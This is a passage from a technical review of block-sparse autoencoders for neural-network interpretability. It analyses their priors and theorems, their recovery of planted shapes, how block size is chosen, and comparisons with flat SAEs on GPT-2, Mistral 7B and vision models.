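A short calculation shows that the most probable explanation of an activation carries a fixed penalty per feature. Fel and colleagues assume that each feature is present independently with probability $\pi$. When it is present, its $b$ coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius $R$ and volume $V$. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior, with the spike at zero and the slab spread over the ball.

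An absent feature adds $\log(1-\pi)$ to the logarithm of the prior, and a present one adds $\log \pi - \log V$. If $m$ of the $G$ features are present, the total is

$$\log p(a) = G\log(1-\pi) - m \log\frac{(1-\pi)V}{\pi} .$$

Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $-\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$, apart from a constant. Changing the sign, multiplying by $\sigma^2$ and dropping the constants leaves the quantity to minimise:

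$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda m, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\frac{(1-\pi)V}{\pi} .$$

For a two-dimensional feature present on 1% of inputs, with $R = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the penalty $\lambda$ is about 0.057. Activating the block is then worthwhile if its contribution is longer than about 0.34, regardless of its direction.

The calculation supports counting active blocks, but it doesn't establish how large the penalty for each one should be. It compares the probability that a feature is exactly zero with a probability density, which depends on the units of the activations. If the feature has 16 dimensions and a radius of 0.5, for example, $\lambda$ is negative, which would reward the autoencoder for activating blocks. $\lambda$ grows with the number of dimensions only if $R$ is large enough, a condition Fel and colleagues omit. These problems matter little in practice,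 because their designs set $k$ directly or tune the penalty.

The slab doesn't have to be flat either. A Gaussian slab gives the same count plus a penalty on the squared length of each active block. A slab whose density falls off exponentially with length gives the group-lasso penalty.

Each of these penalties depends on a block only through its length. The reason is the freedom to rotate a block's axes. For any rotation $Q$,

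$$D_g\, a_g = (D_g Q^\top)(Q\, a_g),$$

so $a_g$ and $Q a_g$ can describe the same contribution and should incur the same penalty. A rotation can turn any vector into any other of the same length, so the penalty can depend only on length. L1 fails this test. Tuesday's coordinates, $(0.62, 0.78)$, add up to 1.40, but after rotating the axes so that one of them points at Tuesday, the coordinates are $(1, 0)$ and add up to 1.

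Applying ReLU to each coordinate would break the same symmetry. It would restrict a block of $b$ perpendicular directions to a cone that fills only a fraction $2^{-b}$ of its subspace, which is a quarter of the plane for the weekday block and 1/64 of the space for a six-dimensional block. Block autoencoders therefore allow negative coordinates and rely on the gate for sparsity.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical because it requires comparing different sets of blocks, and there are about $7 \times 10^{53}$ ways to choose 20 blocks from 4,096. All four designs instead approximate the best choice in a single pass through the encoder, so the prior justifies their objective but not the particular blocks they select.

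The prior also assumes that features occur independently and that their contributions add. Fel and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis about vision models and suspect that applying block sparsity directly to language or video would also be a mismatch. Language and video may have structure that is hierarchical or extends over time, and blocks of directions don't represent either.

### When one feature stays in one block

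Selecting the longest blocks doesn't by itself keep a feature in one block. Two blocks could both span the weekday plane and each encode some of the days, with no reconstruction error and only one active at a time. The vanilla and Grassmannian objectives don't directly penalise this duplication, though it wastes a block that could represent something else.

The SASA penalty does make duplication costly. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that a single block is best under these conditions:

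- The activations contain only one feature and no noise. The feature's values are spread evenly over the full sphere of radius $t$ in a subspace of $d_f \ge 2$ dimensions.
- Each block has at least $d_f$ directions, and exactly one block is active on each input.
- The penalty satisfies $0 < \lambda_{\dim} < t^2/d_f$.

Every global minimiser of the average loss then sends almost every value of the feature to the same block. If $P$ is the projection onto the feature's subspace, that block computes

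$$D_g E_g = \left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\dim}\, d_f}{2t^2}\right) P .$$

The block recovers the whole subspace, but the penalty makes each reconstruction a little too short, by 10% on a unit circle with $\lambda_{\dim} = 0.1$.

The proof compares the variation that each block has to reconstruct with the penalty it incurs. Splitting a feature's values between blocks divides the variation among them without increasing the total. However, any block that handles more than a negligible share of the sphere receives values that vary in all $d_f$ dimensions, so it needs its own map of the whole subspace to reconstruct them well, and each map adds to the total penalty.

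On the unit circle with $\lambda_{\dim} = 0.1$, a single block achieves a loss of 0.19. If one block handles the points nearest the horizontal axis and another handles those nearest the vertical axis, the lowest possible loss is 0.33. Without the $\lambda_{\dim}$ penalty, both arrangements would have zero loss.

A similar calculation for seven evenly spaced weekdays favours one block even more strongly. One block again gives a loss of 0.19, while seven blocks that each handle one day give 0.58. The penalty therefore favours grouping the days whether or not the model treats them as continuous, so a SASA block that contains all seven isn't evidence against the days being separate states.

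The theorem also doesn't guarantee that different features go to different blocks. Take two unrelated on–off features of equal strength, at right angles, each present on half of the inputs and never together. The loss is 0.19 whether they share a block or each have their own. If the features sometimes occur together, sharing a block takes up one place in the active budget instead of two on those inputs. A block may therefore contain several features that are separable or form a mixture, as Engels and colleagues define those terms, so researchers still have to test whether its contents belong together.

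### The missing step to superposition

The theorem covers activations with only one feature, but real activations contain many at once. Extending it would require showing that the encoder and gate select the right blocks when several features overlap, which Dalili and Mahdavi leave for future work.

A related guarantee exists for orthogonal matching pursuit when it selects whole blocks instead of single latents. It finds the correct blocks in noiseless data if the dictionary is already known, the directions within each block are perpendicular, and the number of features present, $s$, satisfies

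$$s < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the largest cosine between directions in two different blocks.

The GPT-2 version of SASA has 20 active blocks, so the guarantee applies only if $\mu$ is below 0.026. Two random six-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically contain a pair of directions, one in each subspace, with a cosine of about 0.15. At that value, the guarantee covers only three active blocks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still work when it isn't met.

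A one-pass encoder has a harder task because it can't subtract features one at a time. Suppose four features of length one are present, and each overlaps an absent feature's block with a cosine of 0.15. If the encoder just measures the activation's component in each block, the component in the absent feature's block can reach a length of 0.6, enough to displace the block of a feature that is present with a strength of 0.5. Training can adjust a free encoder to reduce this interference, but nobody has proved that it does so well enough.

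### How much data a subspace needs

Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that learning a subspace may take less data than learning many separate directions. The data is slow to produce because every training example requires running the language model. For Mistral 7B, producing activations for a million tokens took about 25 times as long as SASA's training computation on them.

If $N$ separate latents cover a feature, each must receive at least one example during training. To be 95% sure of this, an SAE with one active latent needs at least $(N-1)\log(19N)$ examples. Covering a circle with 16 lines keeps the error below a tenth of the radius and, by this formula, requires at least 86 examples. For a feature with many dimensions, $N$ can be enormous.

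They prove that $128\, d_f^2 \log(2d/\delta)\, t^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough to estimate the subspace to within an error of $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the same circle in GPT-2, at 95% confidence, the bound is about 529,000 examples, far more than 86.

But this bound is extremely loose. The theorem assumes noiseless examples of a single feature, and any two distinct points on a circle determine its plane exactly unless they are opposite each other. In general, $d_f$ examples are almost always enough. The comparison therefore favours subspaces more strongly than the published bounds suggest. However, it assumes an ideal estimator that already knows which examples contain the feature, so it doesn't show how much data SASA needs in practice.

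### A nonlinear encoder with experts

Francel's *SMixAE* (2026) also groups dimensions but computes each group with a small nonlinear network. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the encoder applies a linear map and a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. It then divides the result among several "experts". Each expert compresses its share into a vector of a few numbers and stays active if the vector's norm is large enough compared with those of other experts across the batch. The decoder expands the vector with weights specific to the expert, then with weights that all experts share.

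Fel and colleagues attribute SMixAE's difficulties with sums of planted shapes partly to the rectifier, using the cone argument. Recovery improved when they replaced the rectifier with a signed code and selected experts separately for each input.

The cone argument applies less directly to SMixAE than to a block with ReLU outputs, because its compressed numbers can be negative. It compresses each expert's values after the leaky ReLU. An expert with enough internal units could undo the nonlinearity, since subtracting the leaky ReLU of $-u$ from that of $u$ gives a multiple of $u$. Fel and colleagues changed the rectifier and the selection rule together, so we can't tell from the improvement which one caused the problem.

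### Choosing one region or adding several features

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a different model, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). It divides activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation around it. To generate an activation, the model first picks one region, $c$, and then computes

$$x = \mu_c + W_c z + \epsilon,$$

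where $\mu_c$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_c$ are its directions, and $z$ and $\epsilon$ are Gaussian. As in a block, only the subspace that the directions span is meaningful, because rotating them leaves the model unchanged.

Shafran and colleagues fit the model by maximising the likelihood of the activations, so it doesn't need a sparsity penalty or an active budget. They trained 12 MFAs on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with 1,000 to 32,000 regions and ten directions per region. They set the initial centres with k-means clustering.

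To reconstruct an activation, the model computes the probability $r_c(x)$ that each region produced it and averages the regions' own reconstructions:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_c r_c(x)\,\big(\mu_c + W_c \hat{z}_c\big), \qquad \sum_c r_c(x) = 1 .$$

Here $\hat{z}_c$ is the best estimate of the activation's position within region $c$.

An MFA cannot add features together because its weights must add up to one. Suppose an activation is the sum of a point on a weekday circle and a point on a month circle, in perpendicular planes, and the MFA has one region for each plane, both centred at zero. Giving all the weight to the weekday region reconstructs the weekday and omits the month. Equal weights reconstruct half of each, with a squared error of 0.5. No other weights give a lower error, but a block autoencoder with two active blocks has none. Equal weights in an MFA mean that the activation is equally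 likely to have come from either region, not that both features are present.

An MFA can represent the sum with a region that spans both planes, but it then needs a region for each combination of features that occurs. If four out of 100 features are present at a time, there are 3.9 million possible combinations. Bhalla and colleagues identified the same difficulty for SAEs that use landmarks.

Whether this matters in a language model depends on how its activations are distributed. Shafran and colleagues chose their model because earlier studies had found that activations cluster by meaning and vary in only a few ways within each cluster. Some features also can't occur together, since a token can't be both a weekday and a colour word. A region centred on weekday tokens could use two of its ten directions for the ring and the other eight for common effects of context. Their model is less suitable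 for features such as topic, tone and grammatical role, which occur together in many combinations.

An MFA can also split a concept across regions, much as a flat SAE splits a circle across latents. Shafran and colleagues found that broad concepts such as emotions typically span several neighbouring regions. Each region keeps some local structure, but finding the whole concept still requires working out which regions belong together.

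The subspaces an MFA learns may be useful even if its way of combining them is not. In data with planted features, Fel and colleagues selected the few subspaces that best fitted each activation and solved for all their coordinates together, so that their contributions could add. This recovered the planted features much better than the MFA's own averaging. They call the method a heuristic because adding contributions from several subspaces contradicts the assumption the MFA was trained under.

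## Recovery of planted shapes and the choice of block size

No one has proved that block autoencoders work on activations that contain several features at once, so the most direct evidence that they do comes from tests on data with planted shapes. These tests also expose the difficulty of choosing a block size, because researchers have to set the number of directions in each block before they know how many dimensions the features have.

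### Known shapes, four at a time

Fel and colleagues planted 128 features in a space of 128 dimensions. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Each feature had its own randomly oriented subspace of one to three dimensions. The subspaces' dimensions add up to about 237, so these data contain superposition, unlike the data of Bhalla and colleagues, who planted 48 shapes in a space of the same size. Every activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen features, with no noise.

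To score a method, they matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present. They then reconstructed the feature's contribution from that block alone and measured the share of its variance that the reconstruction explained, using only inputs that contained the feature. The ceiling was set by an oracle that is given the subspaces present and solves for the positions by least squares.

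| Method | Score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | |
| Three block designs | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

As described earlier, the repairs are signed outputs and per-input selection for SMixAE, and summing several regions' contributions for the mixture model. The mixture's low score is close to what its averaging rule implies. If four features are present and each has a perfect region at right angles to the others, the best weights are a quarter each, which explains 44% of the variance. The fitted mixture's overall reconstruction levelled off near 47%. Its failure here is therefore weak evidence about the regions that Shafran and colleagues found in language models, where activations may not be sums of this kind.

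### What the flat SAE's score measures

A flat SAE has no blocks to match to features, so Fel and colleagues matched each feature to the one, two or three latents that fit it best, depending on the dimension of the feature's subspace. The latents could take negative values, so the SAE didn't need two opposite latents for each axis, and two latents could in principle capture a circle.

In a summary for Goodfire, Fel and colleagues describe the comparison as the SAE's best $g$ directions against one block of size $g$. The paper's appendix describes a less even match, in which the vanilla design did best with blocks of four directions, more than any planted feature needed, while the SAE was never given more than three. But the SAE's latents were chosen for how well they fitted the feature, an advantage the blocks didn't have.

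The more important limitation is that the score measures how concentrated a feature is, not how much of it the SAE has kept. Suppose an SAE tiles a circle with eight signed latents, one active at a time. Together they explain 98.7% of the circle's variance, but the best two cover only a quarter of the circle, so the score would be 0.25. The gap between 0.53 and 0.95 is good evidence that blocks keep a feature in one place, but it doesn't show that the SAE lost about half of the information.

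Half of the planted features were line segments, which should suit a flat SAE. If the SAE had recovered all of them perfectly, they alone would have brought its average to 0.5, and the curved shapes would have added almost nothing. The published average doesn't show whether this happened or whether the SAE did moderately badly on both line segments and curved shapes.

### Data built to suit blocks

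The planted data satisfy nearly every assumption behind the block designs. Features add together, each stays in a fixed subspace, and all are equally common and equally large. Every example contains exactly four features, and the vanilla design's best setting activated four blocks. Fel and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported the best, which they could identify only because they knew the planted features. The test shows that training can find the right blocks when the block model is true, but not whether the model is true of a network.

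Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, relaxed one of these assumptions. They built a nearly identical set of 128 features, then made a second version in which some features tended to occur together. They trained the Grassmannian design with 256 blocks of three directions each, with four blocks active at a time, and a flat SAE with the same number of parameters. They also tried two ways of regrouping the SAE's latents after training, based on when they were active.

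| | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Individual latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents regrouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Latents regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping closed about 70% of the gap on independent features, which supports the view that the flat SAE had mostly split the shapes across latents rather than lost them. Correlation between features did not affect the blocks, but it hurt the regrouping methods, as we would expect, since they can group two features that occur together as one.

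The blocks still did much worse than in the original test, even though blocks of three directions should have suited these shapes perfectly. The two papers trained and tuned their models differently, and it isn't clear which difference matters. I trust the ordering of the methods, which was the same in both tests, more than a score of 0.95.

### Why reconstruction can't choose the block size

A block of four directions can reconstruct anything that a block of three can, because it can leave the fourth at zero. So if the number of blocks and the number active are held fixed, larger blocks should always reconstruct at least as well as smaller ones. A single block with as many directions as the activation space has dimensions can reconstruct every input perfectly, but it doesn't show which features make up the input.

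Fel and colleagues saw this steady improvement when they trained 288 block autoencoders on DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images. Reconstruction improved when blocks were larger, when there were more of them, and when more could be active. They needed a criterion that penalizes the extra directions, so they took one from information theory.

### Counting the bits in a description

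The minimum description length principle prefers the explanation that lets someone transmit the data in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey had already used it to judge SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). For a block autoencoder with $k$ of $G$ blocks active, the cost per activation has four parts:

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_{\text{code}} + L_{\text{residual}} + \frac{1}{N}L_{\text{dictionary}} .$$

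The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which blocks are active. The other terms are the bits needed for the values inside those blocks, the remaining error, and the dictionary, whose bits are divided across the $N$ activations that share it.

Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 directions, and 32 of them are active on each input. In a flat SAE, specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 362 bits. If the same directions are grouped into 8,192 blocks of four, specifying the 8 active blocks takes about 89 bits. Identifying one latent or one block takes roughly 11 bits, but each block contains four directions.

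This saving comes with less freedom in choosing directions. The flat SAE can choose any 32 directions, including the 32 that the blocks would have used, so with ideal training its residual would be no larger than the block model's. Blocks give a shorter description only if the directions within each block tend to be needed together.

Describing a number with variance $\sigma^2$ takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits, where $\delta$ is the error allowed in the description. A coordinate whose variance is 15 times $\delta$ takes two bits, and one whose variance is a tenth of $\delta$ takes only 0.07. To choose $\delta$, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly fell until the activations had lost 20% of their variance, whereas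 depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to remain.

At the 20% level, the Grassmannian design gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions, and the best size fell slightly as the number of blocks grew. The vanilla design did best with blocks of one to three directions. A block of one direction is a flat SAE, so the advantage of blocks wasn't uniform across designs. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and the grid of sizes is coarse, so they trust the direction of the effect more than any single value.

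Their curves also make a different comparison from the 362 and 89 bits above. Each curve varies the block size but fixes the number of blocks and the number active, so naming the active blocks takes the same number of bits at every block size. A dictionary of 8,192 blocks of four is therefore compared with a flat SAE of 8,192 latents, not one of 32,768. The curves show that extra directions per block are worth the bits they require, up to about three. They are weaker evidence that blocks beat a flat SAE with equally many directions.

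### How many dimensions a block uses

A block may leave some of its directions almost idle, so its size is only an upper limit on the dimension of what it holds. Fel and colleagues measured the part in use with the stable rank, which divides the total variance of a block's output by the variance along its strongest direction:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\max_j \sigma_j^2} .$$

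A block that moves along only one line has a stable rank of 1, and one that evenly fills a ring has a stable rank of 2. On DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near three even when blocks had 16 directions. In their summary, Fel and colleagues describe this as an average over 32,000 concepts and conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions.

But stable rank gives little weight to weak directions. For example, a ring with overtones, like the one Karkada and colleagues derived for the months, might have three planes that hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the variance. It would occupy six dimensions but have a stable rank of only 3.3. The paper's appendix also reports the effective rank, which gives weak directions more weight. By that measure, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of 16 used roughly ten dimensions. "About three" therefore describes where most of the variance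 lies but understates how many dimensions the blocks occupy.

The figure also depends on the model, so three is not a safe default for other kinds of model. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average stable rank of about 5.3 for blocks of 16 in MolmoAct2, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements.

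SASA's nuclear-norm penalty is meant to let each block learn its own dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on sums of eight features drawn from a set of 128, where each feature had between one and eight dimensions. They used 128 blocks of ten directions and measured each block's dimension by counting how many singular values of its map, $D_g E_g$, made up 90% of the map's squared size.

| Dimensions of the matched feature | Effective rank without penalty | Effective rank with penalty |
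|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

The penalty reduced the rank of blocks that were larger than their features needed and barely changed the others, as it should. Explained variance fell from 98.3% to 97.2%. However, a one-dimensional feature still ended up in a block of rank four, so we can use the ranks of trained blocks as a hint that one feature has more dimensions than another, but not to determine how many dimensions either has.

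### Blocks that are too small

A feature with more dimensions than a block needs more than one block. In planted data with features of up to 16 dimensions, Dalili and Mahdavi found that blocks of 16 directions captured almost every feature in a single block. With blocks of eight, features of 12 and 16 dimensions took about two blocks each. Both versions allowed four active blocks for the four features present, so a feature that took two blocks left only two for the other three features.

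| Dimensions of the feature | Variance explained by TopK SAE, 32 active latents | Variance explained by SASA, four active blocks of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| 12 | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 47.1% | 83.0% |

The flat SAE reconstructed three of these five sizes better, even though the data consisted of subspaces. The shortage of places probably explains why one-dimensional features were also reconstructed poorly. With blocks of 16 and twice as many active coordinates, SASA did better than the flat SAE on every size in the table except one-dimensional features.

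A shape can split even when the blocks are large enough to hold it. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and each one split some shapes across two blocks. The affected shapes changed from run to run, and every shape fitted into one block at least once. Doubling or halving the number of blocks didn't help. When eight blocks could be active instead of four, every feature split.

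In this kind of splitting, the two blocks take nearly perpendicular parts of the shape's subspace, as if one held a circle's horizontal coordinate and the other its vertical one. Neither block alone would show a ring. In tiling, by contrast, the blocks take different stretches of the shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 split pairs through training and found that both blocks began to represent the feature early, overlapped for a while and then moved apart. The researchers don't fully understand why.

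Tournament Top-K, a remedy for pairs of blocks that share a feature, starts after a warm-up period. It goes through the blocks from longest output to shortest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. The two blocks in a pair can then no longer be active on the same input, so each has to learn the whole feature, and eventually the more successful one is always selected over the other. On the correlated data, the proportion of shapes recovered well rose from 77% to 90%.

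### Blocks that are too large

Spare directions create the opposite risk, since a block can fill them with an unrelated feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three line segments in a single block of three directions. Such merging barely lowers the recovery scores for planted shapes. If each input contains four of 128 features and one block holds two line segments perfectly, the second segment is present on only 2.4% of the inputs that contain the first, so each would still score about 0.98. With four segments in the block, each would score about 0.93. High recovery scores therefore show that features are seldom split, but they can't rule out merging.

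Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three directions, but couldn't get it to work. When they ranked blocks by length, the three-direction blocks were selected too often and took over the line segments. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size caused the one-direction blocks to be selected too often. Neither penalizing each extra direction nor replacing TopK with a threshold worked. Assigning features to the right blocks would have given a lower loss than using blocks of equal size, but a feature that settled in the wrong block early in training stayed there.

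### Days, months, years and seasons in one block

In GPT-2, a six-direction SASA block that Dalili and Mahdavi call Group 1473 responds to days, months, years and seasons. When they plotted its outputs with PCA, the categories occupied different regions. The block could hold one feature for calendar time or several separate features.

The block was chosen because its output length best separated time words, pooled into a single list, from other text. This method favours a block that covers many categories and would miss one devoted to weekdays. The chosen block's five strongest responses in ordinary text all came from sentences that name a weekday, so it may not respond equally to all the categories.

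A second plot shows the months in a circle, but Dalili and Mahdavi fitted its projection to place them evenly around a circle in calendar order. With six coordinates and only twelve months, such a fit would reproduce about half of the target's variation even if the months were arranged at random. Each season's position on the plot is the average of its months' positions, so it doesn't show how the block represents the words "summer" or "winter".

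The block probably holds what Engels and colleagues call a mixture, since a single token is rarely both a weekday and a month. Their clustering separated days, months and years in the same layer of GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found one block for months and another for weekdays, although there they searched for each category separately.

The case for a single feature would be stronger if the categories used the same directions in the same way, for example if one direction ran from early to late for both weekdays and months. Computing the mixture index on the block's outputs would test whether the categories use the same directions, and moving a weekday's activation along the direction that orders the months would test whether they use them in the same way.

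Another GPT-2 block, Group 1711, contains sports, championships and awards in three distinct clusters. "Football", "Super Bowl" and "MVP" belong to one topic, but it is hard to see what continuous quantity would connect them. A block like this looks more like a small category of separate items than a circle or a curve.

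## Block autoencoders on trained language, vision and robot models

Nobody knows the true features of a trained network, so tests on real models can't check a block against the feature it should hold. Researchers compare block autoencoders with flat SAEs on indirect measures, such as whether one unit (a block or a single latent) responds to a whole concept, or whether editing a unit changes the model's behaviour. Blocks do better on many of these measures. But a block has several directions and a latent has only one, so the results depend heavily on whether researchers count units or directions.

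### A matched comparison on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three flat SAEs (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using the same 300 million tokens of web text. Each autoencoder had 24,576 decoder directions, with 120 active per token. SASA arranged its directions in 4,096 blocks of six and activated 20 blocks per token.

| Measure | SASA | Best flat SAE |
|---|---|---|
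| Full first-letter absorption (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Member prediction | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Cross-entropy score | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automated explanation score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Besides using blocks, SASA was trained with normalised activations and a gradual warm-up of the learning rate, while the flat SAEs had neither. Dalili and Mahdavi didn't train a version of SASA with one direction per block, which would have shown how much these training differences matter.

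### Absorption of letters and of concept families

The first-letter test comes from Chanin and colleagues, who found a latent for words starting with "S" that did not activate on "short". For each letter, Dalili and Mahdavi fitted a direction in GPT-2's activations that indicates whether a word starts with that letter. They then chose up to ten main latents for the letter, keeping each extra one only if it clearly improved detection. Full absorption is how often all the main latents are inactive while another latent supplies at least 40% of the letter's signal. Mean absorption is the average share of the signal that other latents supply when the main ones don't supply all of it.

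First letters are separate categories, not positions on a shape, so this test measures a problem related to tiling rather than tiling itself. Across three widths and three active budgets, SASA had the lowest full absorption in eight of the nine settings but the lowest mean absorption in only four. The table above shows the setting where SASA's lead in mean absorption was largest (11.3%, against 21.7% for TopK). With 60 active directions at the same width, BatchTopK did better than SASA on both measures.

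Dalili and Mahdavi scored SASA's individual coordinates in this test, which may explain why the two measures disagree. When any part of a block is strong enough to activate it, all six of its coordinates become non-zero. The test can therefore fail to count a main coordinate as silent even when it contributes almost nothing, which lowers full absorption but not mean absorption.

The family test uses membership in a word family as its signal and covers ten families, including weekdays, months, colours, countries and animals. Dalili and Mahdavi scored each SASA block as a single unit because a block's axes can rotate freely, so scores for individual coordinates would depend on an arbitrary rotation. SASA had the lowest mean family absorption in all nine settings, although its lead was only half a percentage point at the largest width and budget.

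However, scoring whole blocks lowers absorption partly by definition. Suppose a flat SAE has a general weekday latent that stays silent on Tuesdays, when a Tuesday latent takes over, which counts as absorption. If we put the two latents in one block without changing their directions or the reconstruction, the block is active on every weekday and the absorption disappears.

Grouping the right directions is still an achievement, since random groups of six would seldom contain related latents. It also saves work for anyone interpreting the autoencoder. But the score doesn't show whether SASA learned better directions or only grouped them better. A fair control would group a flat SAE's latents into sixes after training and score each group as a unit. Dalili and Mahdavi don't report doing this.

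### Shrinking the blocks

When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the blocks from six directions to two, keeping the total number of directions and the number active unchanged, mean family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best flat SAE's 46.4%. Mean first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

They tested more sizes on autoencoders half as wide, again with 120 active directions:

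| Directions per block | Mean family absorption | Mean first-letter absorption | Cross-entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.4% | 12.3% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 14.7% | 98.8% |
| 6 | 25.5% | 15.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 13.2% | 98.4% |

Larger blocks had much lower family absorption here, but no lower first-letter absorption. We would expect this if the benefit came mainly from how many directions count as one unit, or if families such as months needed more than two dimensions, so that small blocks had to split them. The trend didn't hold at every budget. With 240 active directions, blocks of eight had higher family absorption than blocks of six (50.5% against 36.6%).

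### Telling Monday from Tuesday

Member prediction tests whether the units that detect a family also identify which member is present. For each family, Dalili and Mahdavi selected the one SASA block, or up to six flat latents, that best detected the family as a whole. They then trained a simple classifier to name the member, such as the weekday, from the values of those units. SASA scored 86.2% and the flat latents scored 68.9%, which is SASA's clearest advantage on GPT-2.

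The selection rule disadvantages a flat SAE that tiles, because a latent qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. Suppose a flat SAE has seven latents, one for each day of the week. Any six of them are enough to identify every day, since if none of the six is active, it must be the seventh day. But each latent is active on only about a seventh of the examples, so the rule excludes them all.

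Some evidence suggests that the rule excluded many latents in practice. In the narrower autoencoders with 30 active directions, raising the limit from six latents to 24 did not change the accuracy of any of the three flat SAEs, which stayed at 49% to 53%, presumably because no more latents qualified. More latents did qualify in the main comparison, and there the higher limit raised the best flat SAE's accuracy from 68.9% to 86.7% and SASA's from 86.2% to 94.8%.

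The test therefore shows that a SASA block often combines what a general latent and several specific ones would represent separately, but not that flat SAEs lose information about the day.

### The cost in reconstruction and explanation

To measure reconstruction, Dalili and Mahdavi replaced GPT-2's activations with each autoencoder's output and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. A cross-entropy score of 100% means the model became no worse, and 0% means it became as much worse as it does when the activations are set to zero. SASA scored 98.7% and BatchTopK scored 99.7%, so SASA's shortfall from 100% was about four times as large.

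This comparison gives every autoencoder the same number of active directions. Matching them on reconstruction instead changes the picture. In the narrower autoencoders, SASA needed about four times as many active directions as a flat SAE for a similar score, but fewer active units:

| Autoencoder | Active units | Active directions | Cross-entropy score | Mean family absorption | Member prediction |
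|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | 20 blocks | 120 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 78.2% |
| Matryoshka | 30 latents | 30 | 98.7% | 26.5% | 52.7% |
| SASA | 40 blocks | 240 | 99.3% | 36.6% | 68.0% |
| TopK | 60 latents | 60 | 99.2% | 43.4% | 66.1% |

SASA's lead in family absorption almost disappears in the first pair and is smaller than the variation between training runs in the second. Its lead in member prediction remains in the first pair but largely disappears in the second. Much of SASA's lower absorption in the headline comparison may therefore come from comparing it with flat SAEs that activate many more units and reconstruct better.

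A language-model judge describes each unit, then uses that description to predict whether new passages activate the unit. The automated explanation score is the share of these predictions that are correct. SASA scored 83.2%, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for the flat SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description fits a block less well because the block combines several related values.

The judge was also given only how strongly a block was active, not the position within it. For a weekday block, a description such as "days of the week" could earn a perfect score without identifying which direction means Tuesday. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that a subspace doesn't come with meaningful coordinates and that interpreting one still often takes manual inspection. Fully explaining a block therefore takes more work than the five-point gap suggests.

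### The ring of months in Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SASA on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with 4,096 blocks of eight directions, and compared it with the flat SAE in which Engels and colleagues had found circles. They looked for latents or blocks that responded to at least a fifth of the occurrences of at least one month name but to fewer than 1% of background tokens. The flat SAE had 77 such latents, and SASA had eight such blocks.

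SASA's eight blocks have eight directions each, or 64 in total, so the two autoencoders used a similar number of directions to represent the months. But SASA leaves a researcher fewer units to find and combine. In the flat SAE, 12 different latents were the largest contributor at some point on the ring of months, compared with only two blocks in SASA. One of those two blocks contained the averages of all 12 months in a complete ring, in calendar order.

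This is good evidence that a block can keep a known ring together in a real language model. But SASA still divided the months' representation to some extent, since a second block and six weaker ones were also present.

SASA also had much lower first-letter absorption than the flat SAE on Mistral 7B (4.4% against 17.0% for full absorption). But the flat SAE had twice as many directions, twice as much training data, an L1 penalty, and about 285 active latents compared with SASA's 80 active directions. In GPT-2, BatchTopK's mean absorption rose from 9.1% to 32.4% as its active budget grew from 60 to 240, so the flat SAE's larger active budget alone might explain much of the gap.

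### Removing and adding months

To test whether Mistral 7B uses these subspaces, Dalili and Mahdavi wrote prompts that repeat a sentence and stop before its last word, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They edited the activation at the first "Monday" and measured the total probability the model gave to weekday names as the next token. They did the same for months.

The removal experiment deleted the part of the activation within the chosen block's eight-dimensional subspace. The addition experiment first replaced the earlier name with an unrelated noun, as in "The report is due in lamp. The report is due in", and then added the block's average contribution on month or weekday names as a steering vector.

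| Edit | Probability of month names | Probability of weekday names |
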